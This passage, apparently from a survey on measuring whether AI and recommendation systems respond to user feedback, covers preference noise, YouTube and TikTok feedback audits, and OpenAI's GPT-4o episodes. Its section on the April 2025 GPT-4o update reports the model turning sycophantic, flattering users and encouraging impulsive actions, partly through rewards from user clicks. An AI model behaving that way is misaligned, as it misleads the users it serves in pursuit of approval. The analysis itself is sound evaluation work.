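Two models fitted to only 60 answers each can disagree even if the person decided the same way both times. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by fitting models to answers generated by a fixed rule. Models from different sessions agreed on about 88 percent of pairs, compared with about 80 percent for real people. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could come from the fitting. The rest may also be noise, because people make mistakes and the artificial rule did not. The decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change, because errors at a constant rate would not make distant sessions differ more than neighbouring ones.

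Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. They compared the 153 people who scored below the median on both kinds of stability with the 147 who scored above it on both. When they trained a small neural network separately on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the less stable group. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 was less accurate than the individual networks for both groups.

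A model can represent someone's preference correctly and still have a higher prediction error. If a person contradicts his own preference in 10 percent of his answers, a perfect model of that preference will still get 10 percent of them wrong.

If preferences change, a model trained on early answers should get worse over time. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the unstable group, errors rose with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions, and the result for the fourth was borderline. The rise was small. For models trained on the first session, the estimated error rate started at 24 percent in the unstable group and 14 percent in the stable one, and each doubling of the number of questions since training added less than one percentage point in either group. Most of the unstable group's extra error was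 therefore present from the start.

Keswani and colleagues also say that this group significantly changed the weight they gave each fact. They base this on a measure of change that rose steeply across sessions. But the measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can't fall, and noisy answers would make it rise faster.

### Separating change from noise

The kidney study's design makes it possible to estimate how many people really changed their minds, by comparing how often answers changed within a session with how often they changed between days. Sessions took about 22 minutes, so if someone gives two different answers to the same question in one session, the cause is probably noise. If the answers differ between days, the cause could be noise or a changed preference. Keswani and colleagues combined the two kinds of repeat into one figure, so the following numbers are invented.

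Suppose 1,000 people each choose between A and B twice. Their two answers differ 10 percent of the time when they answer in the same session and 16 percent of the time when they answer in different sessions. The difference suggests that 6 percent changed their minds between sessions, but this is slightly too low because errors can also hide a change. For example, someone who has switched from A to B might choose A by mistake in the second session.

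If a person's preference has not changed, his two answers differ only when exactly one of them is an error, which happens 10 percent of the time. If his preference has changed, one error makes the two answers the same, so they differ the other 90 percent of the time. If p is the share of people whose preference changed, then

share of answers that differ = 0.10 × (1 − p) + 0.90 × p = 0.10 + 0.80p

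Setting this equal to 0.16 gives p = 0.06 / 0.80 = 0.075, so about 7.5 percent of preferences changed. More generally, if answers differ at a rate d within a session and D across sessions,

p = (D − d) / (1 − 2d)

Applied to the 1,000 people, the result looks like this:

| | People | Answers differ | Answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference changed | 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| Preference unchanged | 925 | 92.5 | 832.5 |
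| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 840 |

Only 42 percent of the people who gave different answers had changed their minds. A system that updated whenever an answer changed would make false updates for 10 percent of the people whose preferences stayed the same, though some of these updates would correct an error in the first answer.

Repeating a question within a session makes it much easier to tell a changed preference from a wrong answer. If repeated answers differ 10 percent of the time within a session, each answer is wrong about 5.3 percent of the time. Suppose A and B are equally popular, and someone answers A twice in the first session and B once in the second. The chance that she now prefers B is only about 60 percent. If she is asked again and repeats B, the chance rises to about 96 percent.

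The calculation assumes that preferences don't change during a session, and that errors are equally likely in both sessions and whichever option a person prefers. It also assumes that people who change their minds are no more error-prone than others. This is doubtful, because people who only slightly prefer one option probably make more errors and change their minds more often.

The assumption that errors are independent is the most likely to fail. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the rate within a session understates the noise. If that rate would have been 14 percent without memory, the formula gives p = 0.02 / 0.72, so only about 2.8 percent changed their minds. A mood that lasts a whole session causes a similar problem, because it affects both answers that day and the difference between sessions then looks like a change of preference. A third session would help detect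 this, since people should return to their old answer once the mood has passed.

The amount of noise also depends on the task, so an evaluator can't apply a figure from kidney choices to a chatbot. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had originally found one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had found it slightly better. Some of the changed judgments may have been shifts to "about equal" rather than reversals. The sample is small, but it suggests that one choice between two chatbot answers is weak evidence of what a user wants, especially if the preference is slight.

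### Ratings before and after a planned event

The survey that Li and colleagues released with HorizonBench covers a wider range of preferences over a longer period. It followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In each of seven rounds, about two weeks apart, participants used a seven-point scale to rate the same 52 everyday preferences, such as those about spicy food, crowded places and competitive environments.

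Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences that it might affect. In the following survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six preferences again. Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 experiences that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5 percent changed preferences by this definition (95 percent confidence interval, 13.2 to 21.9 percent).

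The result depends heavily on how far a rating has to move:

| Minimum movement | Events that changed preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Li and colleagues chose a threshold of three points to capture large changes. Two or four points would also be reasonable, and moving the threshold by one point changes the result far more than sampling error does.

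The more serious problem is that Li and colleagues don't report how much ratings moved when no event took place. They excluded planned events that were delayed or cancelled, and their appendix gives no separate figure for these events or for how far the 52 regular ratings moved from one survey to the next. The 17.5 percent is therefore the rate of large movements after an event, including some that would have happened anyway.

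Noise could account for all of it. If each rating independently had a 13 percent chance of randomly moving three points or more, two to five of the six would do so about 18 percent of the time. It is unclear whether 13 percent is realistic. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who repeated 24 similarity ratings of paired AI responses changed their answers by an average of 0.33 points or less on a five-point scale. That is much less noise, but judging similarity is a different task from rating how much one likes crowds.

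The released data could help answer the question because they include the ratings and record whether each event took place. If large movements followed 10 percent of cancelled events, for example, the events themselves would account for about 7.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. The comparison would be imperfect because whatever cancelled an event, such as an illness, might also change preferences.

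The rate may also be higher than for preferences in general, because participants chose the six preferences they expected the event to affect. Judging by the published age groups, all but one of those who completed the study were between 18 and 39, and 87 percent reported working in data annotation or AI training. People who do this work might give steadier answers than others, or they might rush.

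HorizonBench bases its simulated users' rate of preference change on this survey, so if much of the 17.5 percent is noise, those users change their minds too often. That does not make the benchmark's answers wrong, because the generator decides when each simulated preference changes. But the true rate matters to a developer deciding how readily an assistant should update after a user mentions a life event. Even if none of the 17.5 percent were noise, more than four in five events would not have changed preferences by Li and colleagues' definition.

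### Which changes deserve a response

An evaluator who knows that someone's preference has changed still has to decide whether the system should follow the change. The system could follow the latest preference, keep to an earlier one, or follow only changes the person would endorse on reflection.

Following the latest preference is the obvious default, since it treats people as the judges of what they want now. Son and colleagues' method does this by giving recent data more weight. But someone may have been tired or distracted when they gave their latest answer, and an earlier preference may be a better guide if they thought about it more carefully.

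Keswani and colleagues' position is closest to the third option. They argue that AI should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those from more experience and reflection, and ignore changes caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. They think the choice between an earlier and a later preference depends on why the preference changed, so they don't give a general rule.

We often can't tell from people's choices alone why their way of deciding has changed. In the kidney study, people with stable answers based their decisions on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers are a better guide because they considered more of the information. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better.

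The same problem arises with people whose answers were unstable. They may not have formed a clear preference yet, in which case a system should keep asking. Or they may prefer to weigh many facts anew each time. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could then use their current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies.

Boerstler and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people are indifferent. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving might choose one today and the other tomorrow without making an error or changing his mind. If the choice were between two styles of chatbot answer, the system could safely keep its current style. Leaving a kidney allocation system unchanged is harder to justify, because the outcome matters to the patients.

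Keswani and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend also collecting people's reasons. Li and colleagues' survey did some of this by inviting people to explain ratings at least two points away from what they had predicted. Such explanations could help show whether an unexpected rating came from a new experience or a bad day.

People's accounts of their own decisions can be inaccurate, however. At the end of the kidney study, participants who had completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched their choices least well among people with stable answers, who relied on few facts but said that many were important. The difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in writing. Still, it is a reason to treat people's explanations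 of why they changed as evidence rather than proof.

Letting a system follow only "legitimate" changes also gives its provider a lot of power, because the provider could dismiss an inconvenient change as noise. A user might reasonably resent an assistant that overruled her because she seemed tired. Tiredness can be a good reason for a change, for example if she wants shorter answers late at night.

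A system should therefore require more evidence before adapting when more is at stake. Boerstler and colleagues similarly contrast choosing a snack, where wavering does little harm, with deciding who gets a kidney. If a user asks for shorter answers, an assistant can comply at once and treat the request as temporary until she repeats it, but a system that helps allocate organs should not change its rule because one person answered differently once. Changes in feedback that the system itself caused are a separate problem, because adapting to them could reward the system for influencing people.

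An evaluator can make some progress by going back to people whose answers changed. She can show them both answers, ask which one they stand by and why, and ask again a few days later. Their replies would also contain errors. To see how readily people endorse a change they never made, she should ask the same question of some people whose answers did not change, after falsely telling them that an earlier answer was different.

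## Audits of recommendation systems in use

Researchers can test how a product already in use responds to feedback by giving it feedback and recording what it shows next. This method, called an *algorithm audit*, does not require access to the company's code. Recommendation systems are convenient to audit because they have buttons for negative feedback and produce enough recommendations for researchers to measure a change.

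In three audits of YouTube and TikTok, researchers tested whether telling the service to stop showing a kind of video has any effect. The results ranged from barely any effect to an almost complete one, mostly because the researchers gave the feedback in different ways and counted different things.

### Mozilla's experiment with YouTube volunteers

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment on YouTube for Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. Between December 2021 and June 2022, the 22,722 volunteers who took part installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video and recommendation. Of these volunteers, 6,147 used the button to reject at least one video.

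The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a feedback signal: "Don't recommend channel", "Not interested", "Dislike" or removal of the video from the watch history. In a control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing. The sixth group had no button. Volunteers in the control group also rejected videos, so they could be compared with volunteers whose rejections were sent to YouTube.

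Ricks and McCrosky paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They called a pair a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the methods, 24 research assistants judged 44,434 pairs. A machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the rest of about 163 million. The effect of each control is then

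share prevented = 1 − (rate of bad recommendations with the signal / rate in the control group)

Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, the summary page for its report on YouTube's user controls, reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent.

Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, published some of the underlying rates. In the control group, 39 percent of the judged pairs were bad, compared with 35 percent for both "Dislike" and "Not interested" and 28 percent for removal from the watch history. Tubefilter described the 39 percent as a share of participants, but it is a share of pairs. These rates are much higher than a viewer would experience, because the research assistants mostly judged pairs selected to cover a wide range of likely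 similarity. *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's chapter on the experiment, uses a model to estimate that about 2.3 percent of all pairs in the control group were bad. If the 43 percent reduction held for all pairs, "Don't recommend channel" would cut bad recommendations from about 23 to about 13 in every 1,000 pairs.

In the experiment, bad recommendations became rarer over time after a rejection, but the effect of the feedback did not change significantly between the first week and later periods. Part of the decline probably had nothing to do with the buttons, since interests fade and popular videos change anyway.

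Even with random assignment, volunteers could use YouTube's own buttons, so some members of the control group probably sent real feedback. That would make the buttons look less effective than they are. Volunteers could also keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, and Mozilla concedes that this might justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad.

### YouTube's reply

"Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," a YouTube spokesperson said in a statement that Deccan Herald published. She said that filtering them out could create echo chambers and that Mozilla's report did not account for how YouTube's systems work.

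Part of this dispute is about what the volunteers were rejecting. In one of Mozilla's examples, a volunteer rejected a Fox News clip in which Tucker Carlson criticises Justin Trudeau, and YouTube later recommended a clip of Carlson talking about transgender people. The later recommendation was a failure if the volunteer was tired of Carlson, but not if the volunteer was tired of Canadian politics. One click doesn't show which the volunteer meant, so YouTube has to guess, as does an evaluator who counts similar videos.

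YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option also did not fully block the channels that volunteers rejected. Videos from the same channel as a rejected video made up about 0.4 percent of later recommendations in the control group and about 0.1 percent among volunteers whose button sent this feedback. The option therefore removed roughly three-quarters of these recommendations, although most people would expect it to remove all of them. Some volunteers may have found the channel through a search and watched it again, but Ricks and McCrosky think this is unlikely to explain every case.

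### Automated accounts on YouTube

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested the same controls in August 2022 with programs that behaved like viewers. Each program had its own Google account and one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It first watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each, and then tried 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations, using the same method each time.

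For each topic, five accounts used each method at the same time, and five more only refreshed the homepage, as a control without feedback. Liu and colleagues recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video before the viewing, after it, and after the attempts to remove the topic.

After accounts watched videos on their assigned topic, that topic made up 20 to 37 percent of the homepage, depending on the topic. Among accounts that then clicked "Not interested", the average share across the four topics fell from 28.5 to 3.5 percent. Among accounts that only refreshed the page, it rose from 26 to 34 percent. The response effect, measured as the difference between the two groups at the end, was therefore about 30 percentage points. Among the accounts that clicked, the share fell significantly for all four topics, by an average of 88 percent, but it fell proportionally much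 less for the political left (from 28 to 10 percent) than for the alt-right (from 18 percent to zero).

Here are the two sets of results side by side:

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Ricks and McCrosky) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones |
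| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

Each method's figure for a topic is based on only 50 recommendations, so one video changes it by two percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 88 percent from 11 percent, but not to rank methods with similar figures.

### Why the YouTube results differ

The two studies' results nearly match for "Don't recommend channel" and differ most for "Not interested", which was the least effective control in Mozilla's experiment and the most effective in the automated audit. A change at YouTube probably does not explain the difference, because the automated accounts ran within about two months of the end of Mozilla's experiment.

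The two studies involved very different amounts of feedback. The 6,147 volunteers who used Mozilla's button rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each over several months, on any subject they disliked. The automated accounts gave feedback on one topic through 40 rounds in a few hours, clicking whenever a video from a listed channel appeared on the homepage. A long series of clicks on "Not interested" is strong evidence that a viewer dislikes a topic, but one click may not be. "Don't recommend channel" can block a channel with one click, so repeating it should add less. This would explain why the studies agree about one button and not the other, but it is a guess, because neither study varied the number of clicks.

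The videos left on the homepage are consistent with this explanation. After "Don't recommend channel", at most 2 percent of recommendations came from channels that the account had rejected, but 16 to 24 percent came from other channels on the same topic. After "Not interested", none came from rejected channels and 0 to 10 percent came from other channels on the same topic. YouTube apparently applied repeated clicks on "Not interested" to the whole topic. This seems to conflict with its statement that the controls don't filter out topics, but a large reduction is not a filter, and four topics are too few to show that the same would happen with any subject.

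The results for removing videos from the watch history have a simpler explanation. The automated accounts watched 40 videos and then deleted all 40, so no record of those views remained, whereas a volunteer who deleted one video left the rest of a long history in place.

The volunteers also kept using YouTube between clicks, while the automated accounts watched nothing during the removal phase. The studies differed in where they counted recommendations. Mozilla included the homepage and the sidebar beside a playing video, and found that feedback had more effect on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found that no method significantly affected recommendations beside a video, but with five accounts per method and topic, they could have missed a moderate effect.

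Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube. Those who had used the buttons against unwanted recommendations rated "Don't recommend channel" most effective, at 4.10 out of 5, followed by removal from history at 3.76, "Not interested" at 3.42 and "Dislike" at 2.52. Mozilla's experiment also found the first two most effective, in the same order, which suggests that it is closer than the automated audit to what people normally experience. The automated audit better describes what a determined user could achieve by clicking "Not interested" on every video about a topic and watching nothing else on it.

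Both studies describe the controls as they were in 2022, and Liu and colleagues warn that YouTube often changes its design, so the percentages are best read as results for that period. A more recent audit examines TikTok and continues to follow accounts after they stop sending negative feedback.

### Building and withdrawing an interest on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied TikTok's main feed, which shows one short video after another. Using automated accounts in the phone app, they ran the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run had three phases, and each account saw 200 videos from the feed in every phase.

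In the first phase, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then went to the feed, where it watched every video on the topic and skipped the rest within two seconds. TikTok personalised the feed quickly. Videos on the account's topic made up 44.5 percent of the 200 videos for cooking and for sports betting, and 38 percent for fitness. For an account that skipped everything, the shares were 8.5 percent for cooking and 1.5 percent for each of the other topics.

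Kaplan and colleagues then gave several new accounts the same feed history as the first one. Comparing these copies permits a causal claim because they had the same recorded history and ran at the same time, so any later difference between them must come from what they did next or from chance. Real users who click "Not Interested" probably differ in other ways from those who don't. To check the copying, the researchers compared four copies with their original. The share of cooking videos in the next 200 did not differ significantly among the five accounts, and all five received far more cooking videos than accounts with no history.

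In the second phase, some copies skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then clicked "Not Interested". An initial test on cooking also included copies that simply kept watching. With two accounts for each behaviour, the results were:

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed | Response effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Watched them | 30.5% | |
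| Skipped them | 16% | 14.5 |
| Watched them, then clicked "Not Interested" | 4.75% | 25.75 |

After the clicks, the share of cooking videos did not differ significantly from the share for an account with no interest in cooking. A language model classified the videos, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a check against human labels. The true shares are therefore probably somewhat higher, but the missed videos should affect all the accounts similarly.

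In ten of the fifteen full runs, accounts that clicked saw significantly fewer videos on the topic than accounts that skipped (three of five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting). In the other five, skipping worked about as well as clicking. The full runs had no copies that kept watching during the second phase, so the size of the response to either signal is clearest for cooking.

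The significance tests also somewhat overstate the evidence, because they treat the 400 videos shown to a pair of accounts as independent observations. Watching one video makes similar ones more likely to appear, so the two accounts' feeds could diverge for this reason alone. The agreement across most of the runs is better evidence than the significance level of any one run.

### When an account stops objecting

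In the third phase, one account in each pair continued to skip or click, while the other watched videos on the topic without objecting. Kaplan and colleagues called it a "relapse" if the account that stopped objecting then saw significantly more of the topic than its partner.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
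| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All runs | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The term "relapse" implies that TikTok went back to doing something wrong, which is doubtful for the accounts that had skipped cooking videos. These accounts watched the videos, skipped them, and then watched them again, and TikTok changed the feed each time. If a person did this because they had regained their interest in cooking, a system that kept recipes out of their feed would be failing to respond to their feedback.

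The accounts that had clicked "Not Interested" are harder to judge because their viewing had not changed. They watched videos on the topic in all three phases, and the only change in the third was that they stopped clicking afterwards. TikTok could take this to mean that the user no longer objects, but the user never withdrew the earlier request and may not expect to have to repeat it for every video. As in the thermostat example from the opening section, people may stop complaining because they think the problem is solved.

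The right interpretation depends on the person. Someone who tired of recipes and later became curious again would want the feed to follow what he watches. Someone trying to give up gambling might click "Not Interested" on every betting video for a week and then watch one in a weak moment. His clicks are a better guide than his viewing to what he would want on reflection. The two people could leave identical records on TikTok, so no rule based on those records alone would serve both, but TikTok could ask users whether their earlier request still stands.

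The relapse counts also don't show that TikTok gives more lasting weight to a click than to a skip. After a series of clicks, the feed often had few videos on the topic left, so the account had fewer chances to resume watching them. The same problem affects the comparison between topics. An account with no history sees about 17 cooking videos in 200 but only about three on sports betting, which might be why sports betting relapsed least often. TikTok may also treat gambling more cautiously, but these counts can't separate the two explanations.

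The feed may also have changed in runs without a relapse. Each comparison in this phase used only one account per side. If the account that kept clicking saw 10 videos on the topic and its partner saw 24, the difference would fall just short of significance in a two-sided test at the 99 percent level.

Two additional accounts would make the third phase more informative. One would have no history and would start watching the topic at the same time as the account that used to click. If the topic filled the new account's feed no faster, the earlier clicks would no longer be having any effect. The other would stop clicking and do nothing else, which is difficult on TikTok because every video is either watched or skipped. Kaplan and colleagues checked the copied accounts by listing upcoming videos without registering a view. An evaluator could use the same method to measure the clicks' lasting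 effect before any new behaviour affects the feed.

### When clicks and viewing conflict

The cooking test gives the clearest evidence of how TikTok weighs explicit feedback against conflicting implicit feedback. The accounts that clicked "Not Interested" had first watched the video, which normally increases similar content. The accounts in the first row of the table also watched but did not click. The click therefore accounts for the difference between 30.5 and 4.75 percent, and it outweighed the effect of watching. Clicking without watching might reduce similar content even more, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

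On YouTube, earlier clicks had little or no detectable effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, where the video itself may be the best evidence of what the viewer wants at that moment. They had more effect on the homepage, where YouTube has less information about what the viewer wants at the time. A viewer who has rejected political videos on the homepage and then opens one should expect to see more political videos beside it.

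Recommendation services have a practical reason to rely on viewing data, because they have much more of it than explicit feedback. Mozilla's volunteers without the one-click button gave about 37 pieces of explicit feedback for every 1,000 videos they watched, and people who install software to study YouTube probably give more than most. The design of the service affects this rate. Volunteers with the button gave about 80 per 1,000 videos. That difference was not statistically significant because people varied so much, but among those who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the button raised the rate from 23 to 50 per 1,000, which was a statistically significant increase.

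Viewing can also mislead a service, since people sometimes watch things they would rather not see. One of Mozilla's volunteers removed from her history a video about how a grandmother's weekly lunches of cookie dough affected her bones. For three months, YouTube kept recommending videos about people harmed by antacids, glowsticks and soy sauce. If she watched some of them, YouTube had conflicting evidence about what she wanted. If she watched none, it had only her request and whatever was left of her history. The published timeline lists recommendations but not views, so it doesn't show which happened. Future experiments of this kind should report both.

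### What an audit can and cannot establish

An audit tests the whole product, including the stored history, the ranking rules and the buttons. Laboratory tests usually give the system feedback directly, so they can't detect when a control works well but few people find it. In practice, a service with such a control is unresponsive to everyone who doesn't know about it. About 44 percent of the people in Liu and colleagues' survey did not know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button. TikTok puts its version in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

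Automated accounts make audits more precise by behaving in ways that few people do. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts had one interest and rejected it with perfect consistency. They never liked a video, followed anyone or took up a new interest to replace the old one. Real users may get a weaker response because they are less persistent, or a stronger one because they watch something else instead. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that people would see the same effects. They also point out that a statistically significant reduction can be smaller than a user expects, so their results are compatible with complaints that the button doesn't work.

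YouTube's response to "Not interested" varied considerably among only four topics, three of them political, so it could also differ for diet videos or a former partner's favourite band. An audit describes a service at one moment, and an unannounced change in how much weight YouTube gives to a click would make earlier results out of date.

None of the three audits measured whether a service removed videos that the user still wanted. Someone who rejects videos about crash diets may want to keep those about marathon training. If the service removed both, these audits would record an improvement and miss the loss of the marathon videos. An evaluator could detect such losses by giving each account two related interests, rejecting one and tracking both.

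Repeating an audit regularly on many topics would require automation. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns by trial and error which actions steer TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic. In one experiment, the program received twice as much negative mental-health content as a comparison account. The experiments steered the feed towards topics, but the same approach could search for the quickest way to remove a topic from the feed.

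An experiment could also combine the strengths of the YouTube studies. Volunteers would choose a topic they really want to stop seeing, and a browser extension would record what they watch. It would also randomly assign how many feedback clicks they should make and whether those clicks reach YouTube. This would show how much repeated feedback matters without relying on artificial viewers, though the sample would include only people willing to install the extension.

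The TikTok design could be adapted to a chat assistant that remembers its users. An evaluator would have several accounts express a preference, such as for detailed answers, have some of them withdraw it, and then check whether the change lasts in new sessions where the accounts don't mention it. Identical histories would be harder to create than on TikTok because the assistant's replies become part of the history. Two accounts that send the same messages will receive different replies, and the assistant may then store different notes about them. The evaluator would therefore need many pairs of accounts, including some in which neither account withdraws the preference.

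## Records of how providers changed AI assistants after feedback

Comparing matched accounts can't detect changes that a provider makes for everyone, such as a new model or new rules. The evidence that a provider responded to feedback in this way is a dated record showing that people complained or answered a survey and that the company later changed a model or a rule. An evaluator then has to work out whether the feedback caused the change.

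### Comparing successive versions

The evaluator sends the same prompts to successive versions of the assistant and compares the answers. She needs several measurements from before the feedback, because the behaviour may already have been changing. She also needs to measure a behaviour that nobody complained about, for comparison.

In this invented example, people start complaining after version 4 that an assistant flatters them, but nobody has complained about its habit of turning short answers into lists.

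| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers (%) | 60 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 30 |
| Needless lists (%) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 34 |

Flattery fell by 21 points between versions 4 and 5. But it had already been falling by 3 points per version, so the evaluator would have expected 48 percent in version 5 even without complaints. That leaves a fall of 18 points. Needless lists fell by 6 points, perhaps because version 5 writes more plainly in general. Subtracting that fall as well gives

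effect = (48 − 30) − (40 − 34) = 12 points

This is the difference-in-differences calculation from the opening section, adjusted for the earlier trend. It assumes that the other changes in version 5 affected flattery and lists equally. One comparison behaviour isn't enough to check this assumption, so several are better.

The evaluator should run each prompt many times and save the answers as she goes. Providers withdraw old versions, and developers who can still use an old model may not get the standing instructions and memory that came with the consumer product.

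Even a reliable estimate of 12 points would not show that the complaints caused the fall. The provider might have planned the change months earlier, or made it in response to a lawsuit or its own tests. To identify the cause, the evaluator needs to know who made the decision, when, and on what evidence. Usually the only account comes from the provider, which has a reason to present itself as responsive to feedback, so its account is more credible where it admits a mistake.

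### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside summary of the episode, records that users complained that it was fawning.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable of the company's response. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and staff monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days. Late on Sunday they changed the assistant's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the full reversal was complete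 after about five.

User feedback had also helped cause GPT-4o's sycophancy. During training, several reward signals rate the model's answers, and highly rated answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

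The clicks may not have been the main cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks each of these changes may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial by itself. To find out how much the clicks mattered, OpenAI would have to train the update again without them and compare the results. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed three days later.

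Different people's feedback counted at different stages. Before the release, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The group seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users and released it. After the release, a much larger group of users could object.

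OpenAI's standard test results had also looked good, because none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Schwartz and colleagues warn that fixed tests in general have this weakness, since some failures appear only in use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one way to find such failures, in which a reasoning model examines how users respond in real conversations and works out what the assistant did wrong.

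The speed of the reversal makes it unlikely that OpenAI had planned it before the release. It is harder to say how much the complaints contributed, because OpenAI's staff were also watching internal signals, some testers already had doubts, and the company may have worried about bad publicity.

An evaluator who had run the same prompts before the update, during it and after the reversal would have good evidence of its effects. If flattery rose with the update and fell when the old version returned, any other cause would have to have coincided with both changes. She would need to exclude answers from Monday 28 April, when some users probably had the old version and others had the update with new instructions.

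Restoring an old version doesn't show that the provider will avoid the same mistake next time. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. The drop is consistent with these promises, but the evidence is only two measurements from OpenAI's own test, with no other behaviour for comparison.

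### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer style and others because they had built their work around it. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and it returned within days. About a week after the launch, OpenAI also said that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. It added that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, which was a useful check because sycophancy had been a problem in April.

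OpenAI responded faster than it had in April, but the two response times aren't a fair measure of how willing it was to listen. It could restore GPT-4o quickly because the model was still running for developers. Retraining GPT-5 to satisfy the same people would have taken much longer.

After users complained about losing GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers but not for the much larger group who used ChatGPT for free. The complaints can't show how many people wanted the old model, because those who preferred GPT-5 had no reason to complain. OpenAI may have been worried about losing subscription income. The component that chose which model would answer also had technical trouble on launch day, which made GPT-5 look worse than it was, and bringing back GPT-4o was a quick remedy for that too.

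To detect most of this response, an evaluator would have had to record which models each type of account could choose. Running the same prompts on successive models would miss most of it, because GPT-4o did not need to change and GPT-5 remained the default.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about six months after restoring it. Users got 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty in August. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that feedback from people who liked it had shaped the personality of newer models.

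That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing who was counted. If it included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among users who could choose it was higher. For example, if one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who paid. Another possible reason for the retirement, besides low demand, is that several families had by then sued OpenAI over harm they attributed to GPT-4o.

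If the newer models gave these users what they had valued in GPT-4o, retiring it did not undo OpenAI's response to their feedback. To test this, an evaluator could have saved GPT-4o's answers before 13 February and asked its regular users to compare them with the newer models' answers, without telling them which model wrote which.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

In both GPT-4o episodes, users complained without being asked. OpenAI has also asked members of the public about its Model Spec, a published document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published on 27 August 2025, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and a third lived in the United States.

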